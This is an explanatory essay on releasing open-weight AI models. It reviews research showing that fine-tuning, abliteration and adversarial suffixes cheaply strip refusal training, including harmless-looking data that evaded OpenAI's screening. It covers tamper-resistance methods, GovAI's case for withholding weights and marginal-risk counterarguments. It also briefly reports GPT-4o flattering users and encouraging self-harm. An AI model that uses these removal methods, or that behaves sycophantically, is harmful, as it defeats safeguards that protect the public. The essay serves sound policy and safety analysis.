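# What Removable Safeguards Imply for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

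## How safeguards are removed from open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights and the model's code are enough to run it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. Their developers usually don't release the training data or training code, so the older term "open source" fits these models badly. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface.

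Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that published weights let people without that money study a model, adapt it to a neglected language or a medical practice, and run it without sending private data to another company. The same access lets people remove a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use.

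Refusal training, the safeguard that matters most here, comes late in a model's development. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up much of what the text contains, including harmful knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, which shifts its weights slightly. Fine-tuning can teach a model to hold a conversation, to write in a house style or, in refusal training, to decline harmful requests.

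*Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models to give safe answers. Staff first collected hostile prompts and paired them with safe answers for the model to imitate. Meta also trained a separate model to score answers for safety, and used the scores to reward the chat model for safer answers. Finally, Meta had the chat model produce answers with an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give similar answers without the instruction. Meta hired more than 350 people for the first step alone, according to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023).

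### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

A company that hosts its own model can use safeguards beyond refusal training. It can run filters, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. Some filters match keywords, while others use a second language model to judge the text. The company can also monitor use over time, ask customers to identify themselves, and ban users who break the rules.

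A developer can ship filters alongside published weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them switched off, a step that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial. Monitoring and account bans disappear, because the downloaded copy runs on a machine the developer cannot see and needs no account. Refusal training survives the download because it is stored in the weights, so an open-weight chat model will normally refuse an ordinary user's request for malware. But the refusal depends on those weights, which the user is free to change.

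The developer also gives up the chance to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because OpenAI could not withdraw the copies already made. Sites that distribute models can delete their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users, but not for determined ones who can find or have kept another copy.

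Some closed models fall between these two cases. OpenAI and other companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the altered model without holding its weights. Customers can therefore alter the refusal training too, but the company keeps its filters and can still close accounts. One of the best-known removal experiments used a service of this kind.

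### The 2023 experiments

In autumn 2023, four research teams that shared some members reported that a small amount of fine-tuning removes most of a model's refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion weights). They wrote 330 harmful test instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst grade. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did. For the Llama model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. None of the test instructions appeared in the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised the bad answers.

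OpenAI screened uploaded training data at the time, but as far as the researchers could tell, the screening caught none of theirs. They then prepared ten more examples with no harmful content, so moderation software had nothing to flag. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples raised the rate from zero to 87.3%.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the safeguards. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. They suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. A firm that adapts a model for a school app can therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing.

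In a later policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries much the same risk as an open-weight one. Their own figures support this for refusal training, but a host has more defences available. Qi and colleagues found that mixing a hundred examples of safe behaviour into a hundred harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is still far above the rate before training, but a company can impose such a mixture on every customer, while nobody can impose it on a person training a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that a host can detect such an attack and revoke access afterwards, though OpenAI's screening in 2023 shows that a host may fail to detect it.

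The other three teams worked on downloaded weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, took eight chat models from five organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates and fine-tuned each on about 100 harmful examples, which took an hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. They then tested the models with 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had excluded from the training examples. The original models broke safety rules in answering between 0% and 25.5% of these questions, and the altered models did so for 98% or more. About 100 examples were enough to undo Meta's safety training of the Llama models, which had used roughly 100,000. Although the training examples were all in English, the altered 13-billion-weight Llama model also broke the rules on 98.5% of the questions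 in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

Size offered little protection. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, then the most capable open-weight model released. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model kept its general ability, scoring 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 0.62 for the original.

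Gade and colleagues got a similar result with the 13-billion-weight version. Undoing its refusals cost under $200, while they estimated that the computing time to train the model had cost Meta about $553,000. On a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 2%, although the team detected refusals there only by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". On a second set, which the team wrote, three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model complied with 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of requests for hate speech.

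The cost has since fallen further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes of computing time for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version in five minutes for under $0.50. The first figure is not directly comparable with the previous year's $200, which also paid for training data. The paper instead compares GPU time, which fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues treats it as settled that safeguards are "much easier to remove" when the weights are public, and cites many later studies. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to undo, with modest success so far.

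### How one modified copy reaches many users

Bengio and colleagues point out that most chatbot users could not carry out any of these experiments, and that many who could have no reason to. But the problem is not limited to a small group of skilled attackers, because not every user has to repeat the work.

People who want a model without safeguards do not have to remove them themselves, because someone else can share a modified model as a file. Some fine-tuning methods keep this file very small by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a compact set of extra numbers that the computer applies on top of them. Lermen and colleagues compare these add-ons to software plugins. The add-on in *Badllama 3* is under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach it to remove the refusals immediately, without training data or any understanding of how the removal worked.

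Gade and colleagues kept their modified model, data and method private, as did Lermen and colleagues. But other developers had already publicly released a Llama 2 variant that they had trained to have no guardrails. When Gade's team tested it in 2023, it refused 13% of the 520 standard instructions, while Meta's own version refused 99%.

The supply has grown a great deal since. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, was hosting more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. These tags signal that somebody has removed the safeguards. "Abliterated" refers to a 2024 finding by the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses,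 and that removing that part makes the model far more willing to answer. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or for what, and a tag doesn't prove that the removal worked well.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model without refusals, since its maker may have had no such purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that removal merely "turns a model into an answering machine". In early October the site took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model. The copy's name advertised it for offensive hacking, but other models marketed for the same purpose stayed up, and the company did not explain why. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards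 themselves, but thought that free distribution to everyone created an obvious further risk. That seems right, because once one skilled person uploads a modified model, unskilled users no longer need to know how to remove the refusals.

### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

All of these experiments show that a model will now attempt requests it used to decline, but they don't show that its attempts are any good.

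There is strong evidence that removing safeguards exposes what the model had already learned. Ten examples are too few to teach a model chemistry or programming, and Qi and colleagues changed the smallest Llama 2 model with just five updates to its weights. The altered models also complied with kinds of requests that were not covered in their new training. Henderson and colleagues infer that such fine-tuning removes the guardrails and "reveals undesirable underlying behaviors" without adding new ones. In a small illustration, Gade and colleagues asked three versions of the same model for a scam email requesting $10,000. The version from before safety training wrote one, Meta's finished chat model refused, and the version with its refusals removed wrote one.

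A model without refusals is therefore about as dangerous as its underlying knowledge and skill. If it learned little virology in pre-training, it will still answer questions about viruses, but its answers will be poor. The 2023 papers did not test whether a person could succeed by following the altered models' instructions. Two annotators working with Yang and colleagues rated 76% of one altered model's answers as extremely harmful, but they judged only the text.

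Training a model to do something new takes more work than removing its safeguards. The attacker has to find or write specialised material, pay for more computing time, and know enough about the subject to tell whether the model's answers have improved. Access to the weights makes this possible too, and Casper and colleagues list it as a separate form of tampering from removing safeguards. It already happens with image generators. Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Gade and colleagues expected fine-tuning to make Llama 2 considerably better at tasks such as deception, but they did not test this.

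The boundary between a model's willingness and its skill is somewhat blurred. Several of the models that Yang and colleagues altered scored higher on a test of general reasoning afterwards, and one rose from 41.3 to 49.6. The paper suggests that safety training may have reduced the original model's performance. Other models scored lower after they were altered. Testing a model with its refusals in place can therefore mislead a developer about its skill as well as its willingness, so the developer cannot judge the danger of a release from the behaviour of the version it plans to publish.

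The models of 2023 were probably not very dangerous even without their safeguards. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly every refusal from the best open-weight model then available, but described the scope for misusing models of that time as limited, citing two early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Gade and colleagues were less sure, and wrote that the full extent of the harm Llama 2 could do was unknown. Both teams expected later models to be more dangerous and urged developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before publishing its weights.

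## The argument for withholding some models

In September 2023, a few weeks before the fine-tuning experiments appeared, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a case for keeping the weights of some future models private. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights are public. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

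1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can get round its safeguards, and no known method reliably prevents this.
2. A developer cannot take published weights back.
3. A developer deciding whether to publish must therefore judge the model by what it can do without safeguards, including what other people could train it to do.
4. Some models of the near future, judged in this way, will be able to help people cause extreme harm.
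5. Developers can provide much of the benefit of openness by safer means.
6. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of those models, at least at first.

The authors define extreme harm as serious physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a benchmark. They worry most about biological and chemical weapons and about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

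### What the paper claimed in 2023

The conclusion does not cover the models of 2023. Seger and colleagues wrote that these models arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, and that open release had so far done far more good than harm. They tied the threshold to ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and thought it prudent to assume the next generation could reach it. They thought better defences might one day make a withheld model safe to publish, which is why the conclusion includes the words "at first".

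The threshold is a fixed level of ability. Seger and colleagues chose the term "highly capable" over "frontier" so that a dangerous model would still count as dangerous after newer models surpassed it.

The paper came out before the main experiments on refusal training, and its own evidence that safeguards can be removed was thinner. Several technical researchers had told the authors privately that a user could disable the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting a single line of code. But that filter was a separate program attached to the model, so the example didn't show whether refusals stored in the weights could be removed. The autumn experiments later provided evidence that they could. On fine-tuning, the authors mostly reasoned from what access to weights makes possible, and they judged that adding a dangerous ability would be harder than removing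 a filter.

By the authors' estimates, cost was unlikely to stop an attacker. They estimated that the computing needed to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, but anyone could run the finished model on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

Their forecast about future models has partly come true. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to a new closed model, Claude Opus 4, in 2025. The company did this as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average, so they have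 probably passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability. Testing is needed to determine whether they have also passed it in the abilities that worried Anthropic.

### Why irreversibility matters

A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has already published. If wrongly withholding a model and wrongly publishing it were equally bad, this would favour waiting, because the developer can correct only the first mistake.

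Publishing a safer version does not solve the problem, because users have to choose to install it. Seger and colleagues point out that people normally want software updates, which fix faults that could hurt them, whereas a safety update to an AI model often removes something the model could do. Both criminals and people who use an image generator for nude art may therefore have a reason to keep the old version. Licences are not much more effective at preventing misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

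Some developers of open-weight models accept this point. Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models called Inkling and then published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which acknowledges that release is irreversible and recommends opening models in stages as the evidence allows.

Although releasing a model's weights is irreversible, who should carry the burden of proof is still disputed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that regulators permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that without systematic testing people may not discover that a model is dangerous until after its release. The two positions differ mainly over models whose danger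 is uncertain. For those, waiting makes sense if the developer uses the time to test the model or to let others prepare. Otherwise, the delay just deprives users of the model.

Waiting also helps only if the weights stay secret. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of the first LLaMA model, and someone leaked them within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be common.

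Defenders of openness add that publication helps people fix problems as well as exploit them. This is often true of ordinary software, because many people look for flaws, a patch usually repairs a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Seger and colleagues doubt that it is true of advanced AI, because researchers often cannot locate the cause of a model's bad behaviour, their repairs tend to be partial, and nobody can make users of a downloaded model adopt them. Seger and colleagues call their view that openness will increasingly favour attackers tentative, since the balance differs between models and uses.

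A case from 2026 counts against the argument for withholding some models. After OpenAI agents carried out a hack in July, Hugging Face analysed the incident with an open model because its questions triggered the security filters of closed ones, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article. A company that hosts a closed model could exempt trusted defenders from its filters, but it would have to arrange this before the emergency.

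### Closed models have weaknesses too

Keeping the weights private does not make refusals secure. Users can bypass a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes (2026) concludes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting downloads blocks one route to an altered model but does not address the deeper weakness, which is fine-tuning itself.

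Seger and colleagues give the usual reply that a host can monitor fine-tuning and respond to abuse. OpenAI's screening missed the attack by Qi and colleagues, but a host that learns of such a failure can improve its screening for every customer at once. The developer of a downloaded model has no comparable remedy, so hosted and downloaded models carry similar risks only while the host's controls are failing.

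Published weights can even make closed models easier to trick. Seger and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters automatically. When a user added such a string to a harmful request, the model complied. Such strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have.

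Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also objects that if companies and governments restrict good models without offering an alternative, people will move to tools and suppliers that nobody supervises. Gomes cites as evidence a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show people evading controls on hardware and workplace software. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer declined to publish a particular model, because people could use the next-best open model without evading any controls.

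The objection is also narrower than it first appears. Gomes expects that restricting the weights while offering monitored, subsidised cloud access would keep more activity open to audit, and the GovAI paper also calls for developers to offer alternatives. Gomes would still rather publish the weights and build controls into the chips that run them, such as a hardware record of training runs, but acknowledges that these controls would not constrain people who already own older chips.

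### Attempts to make safeguards last

The case for withholding would lose its first premise if developers could build safeguards that stay in place after the weights are public. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard when the attacker has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier methods of increasing it and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights.

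O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to stop the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They listed terms from papers on hazardous biology and removed every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Even with this second check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text.

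The filtered models scored much lower on multiple-choice questions that tested the target subject through biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other areas. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what the team's comparison methods withstood.

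Unlike refusal training, filtering tries to leave the model without dangerous knowledge. This fits the GovAI argument quite well, because a developer who judges a filtered model by its abilities without safeguards may find it safe to publish.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the four-option test questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. A far more capable model might work out the removed information from ordinary biology.

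Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. The same model can be written with different weights that produce identical answers but respond differently to further training. They rewrote the published *Deep Ignorance* models in this way before attacking them. The rewritten filtered model learned the attack's training questions as well as the ordinary unfiltered one, reaching 69.3% accuracy against 68.9%. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the filtered one, although it had seen all the dangerous text. They also give a mathematical example of a model that holds no information about a task and still recovers it in a single step.

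These results undermine the idea that removing data guarantees resistance, but they are weaker evidence that filtering is useless. Rosati and colleagues ran only three attacks on each version, each 293 steps long, and limit their conclusion about the *Deep Ignorance* models to those runs. On questions the attack had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered one 60.0%, though three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. Nobody has yet reported whether the same trick defeats filtering in a long attack.

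Filtering has another drawback, since the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help someone make a vaccine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the company AE Studio with two researchers at Anthropic, describes a method meant to keep such knowledge in a removable part of the model. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text, while the rest of the model keeps working.

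The team tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million weights. Deleting a module resisted later fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than "unlearning", in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. In further tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering. One training run did the work of training five separate models. A developer could presumably publish the core and keep the sensitive modules for approved users, although the paper focuses on models that developers host.

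Removal is incomplete because related subjects overlap. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as a standard model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen those stories did about equally well. The fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed ability. They measure the success of their modules against filtering, so the doubts that Rosati and colleagues raise about filtering may apply to the modules too.

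Developers can thus make a dangerous ability harder to restore, but they cannot reliably prevent its restoration. *Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review reached the same conclusion, citing a recent preprint that found that no current approach can withstand every tampering attack.

### What structured access cannot replace

One premise of this argument is that safer methods can provide much of the benefit of openness. This depends largely on structured access, which gives chosen users controlled access to a model without publishing its weights. Seger and colleagues consider three benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, faster progress, and wider control over AI.

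Those who favour withholding some models propose other ways to let outsiders scrutinise them. A developer can give independent auditors a special research interface or a private copy of the weights, hire outside experts to attack the model before release, and pay members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. It can also release a model gradually and watch for trouble. These measures would serve many researchers, but someone has to decide who gets access, and proponents want that decision to be independent of the developer. Some research on a model's internal workings requires the weights. Private copies meet that need but can leak, as happened with the first LLaMA model.

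Control is harder to replace, because a user with structured access still depends on the provider, who can raise the price, change the model or end the service. Mozilla illustrates the value of ownership with a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models under a licence keeping the recordings with the communities that gave them, and with East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. These examples count against a rule that closes open models in general, but not against withholding a highly dangerous model, since a cassava model that fits on a phone is far below the GovAI threshold.

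The stronger version of the objection concerns the most capable models. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that rent out computing power, and that only 30 of those countries have the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A country that can neither train a leading model nor download one must send its data to a foreign company and accept that company's terms. Seger and colleagues suggest addressing this problem through democratic oversight of AI developers' decisions. That could give the public a say over a company, but it would not give anybody their own model, and it would do little for people in countries whose governments have no authority over the developer.

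According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger, the GovAI paper's lead author, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Seger was by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. The 2023 paper had already listed wider control among the main benefits of openness. Withholding a model therefore has a real downside even when structured access works well, and the danger has to be serious enough to justify it.

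### A framework from a developer of open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this reasoning into a procedure. It was written for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the leading GLM models. The framework starts from the benefits of openness, including the diffusion of power. It then accepts GovAI's premise that a developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, and should disregard the released version's refusals.

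They also recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. With a closed model, monitoring and account bans reduce some of the risk, so a developer can tolerate more dangerous abilities. Published weights are available to everyone at once, including teams with resources comparable to the developer's, and skilled users can share altered copies with unskilled ones. An ability that would be acceptable behind a company's controls may therefore be too dangerous to publish. The threshold also depends on how well society can cope. For example, a given level of biological knowledge is less dangerous if laboratories that make DNA to order screen what customers request.

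The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of how people use them.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by the sites that host models. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offers it through its own service while deciding about the weights.
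- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again.

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can no longer withdraw it, so hosting sites, defenders and governments have to respond instead. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the cautious approach.

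The procedure leaves the developer much discretion. Its red lines come from an earlier framework, and the developer makes an overall judgement about attackers, abilities and society's defences without a formula for combining them. The procedure is also voluntary, whereas Seger and colleagues thought governments would need to enforce such rules through licensing, liability or fines because developers might not adopt them unprompted. Under the procedure, developers compare each model with the tools already available, on the grounds that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can do.

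## The reply that only added risk counts

The main reply to GovAI's case for withholding weights also rests on that comparison with existing tools. It holds that only marginal risk counts, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by other models and tools. Marginal risk equals R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and R₀ is the expected harm if it does not.

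The fine-tuning experiments show that a developer cannot count on refusals to keep R₁ low. They provide no evidence about R₀, which depends on search engines, textbooks, rival models and society's defences. If a model without refusals gives a would-be attacker only information available in a library, the two quantities are nearly equal and publication has added almost no risk. Someone can therefore accept that every safeguard can be removed and still reject the conclusion that the developer should keep the weights private.

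### A study without an internet group

An early attempt to measure the danger shows why the comparison matters. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain a pandemic influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, Meta's own and one with its refusals removed, and the altered version was more helpful. The team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developers had safeguarded the models.

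The hackathon had no group working with the internet alone, so it could show what removing the refusals changed but not what having the model added. Participants with only a search engine might have done just as well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noting that accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already public. They also cite two studies from early 2024 that made the comparison and found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access in finding the information an attack requires.

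Those two results concern the models of their time, while Gopal and colleagues forecast that future models will add danger. Their paper also points out that a model can give a tutorial drawing on several fields at once, which a search engine does not offer. But the forecast still needs a measurement of how much danger present models add, and the hackathon did not provide one.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

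Kapoor and Bommasani's 23 co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all have a stake in openness, alongside academics from several universities. They adapted a method from computer security, where analysts describe an attacker before judging a defence. For any one kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, by what means and with what resources.
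2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters against scam emails.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences against the addition, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

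Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the list and found six incomplete. The six included the hackathon study and the GovAI paper, which they assessed on cyberattacks. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot establish by itself that open models increase the risk.

The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for the first, automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for it, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

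The second was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but people can fine-tune an open image generator on a particular person, and others can then use the result without any skill. Many such generators run on a laptop or phone, so recalling them is not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk here and no easy defence.

They also acknowledge that the method has limits. It provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

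### The US government's review

The US government adopted the same approach a few months later. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered a report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, prepared it. The NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July.

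The order concerned general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The order thus already had officials disregard a model's refusals, as GovAI recommended.

NTIA defined marginal risk by three conditions. The risk must be greater for open models than for comparable closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. Where the government is considering restrictions on weights, future open models must also add risk beyond that of the open models already public. A danger has to meet all three conditions to count in favour of a restriction.

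On safeguards, NTIA sided with the researchers who had removed them. It accepted that removal limits the value of adding safeguards to an open model, and that a host's countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public. It based these findings on the comments, existing research and its discussions with experts, and conceded that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited.

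It still did not recommend restrictions. In its view, no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. A person who knew how to make such a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The agency found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to monitor the risk in three stages:

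- Collect evidence, by supporting research and by encouraging audits and disclosures or, if appropriate, compelling them.
- Evaluate it, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones.
- Act if the evidence calls for it, by restricting access to models or by other means.

This plan's weakness is its timing, as NTIA recognised. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come after its release. The agency proposed treating closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably show similar abilities "within months or years". The warning is useful only if the government can test, decide and act before open models catch up. Mozilla estimated in 2026 that the gap was about four months, which leaves little time.

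### Meta's case for openness

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in the same month as the NTIA report. The essay divides possible harms into unintentional ones, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, and intentional ones, in which somebody uses a model to hurt people.

Zuckerberg argued that unintentional harm is less of a concern with open models because many people can inspect them and fix their faults. In a passage quoted by Time, he said open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason. His argument does not address the removal of safeguards, which is deliberate.

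One of the essay's two arguments about intentional harm is that models learn from material already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than information anyone can quickly find with a search engine. This marginal-risk argument answers the removal problem, provided the comparison uses a model with its refusals removed. The essay mentions testing before release but does not describe any test of Llama with its safeguards off.

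The other argument is that governments and large companies can use their own AI, with far more computing power, to keep smaller bad actors in check. This argument still holds if refusals are removed, because it doesn't depend on them. How well this defense works varies with the threat. A large company can scan its software for flaws faster than a small gang can. More computing power is less help against a pathogen once it is spreading, since people still have to make and distribute vaccines.

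### Meta withholds a model, then publishes a smaller one

A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter dated July 30, 2025, he promised to share as widely as possible the benefits of AI far more capable than people, but added that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was the first large test of that caution. By then, Meta had published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy for judging catastrophic risks. Under this policy, staff typically assess a model before adding safety measures, and the same process covers open and closed releases. This partly provides the test that was missing for Llama, although a model without safety measures may be less dangerous than one that an attacker has trained for harm.

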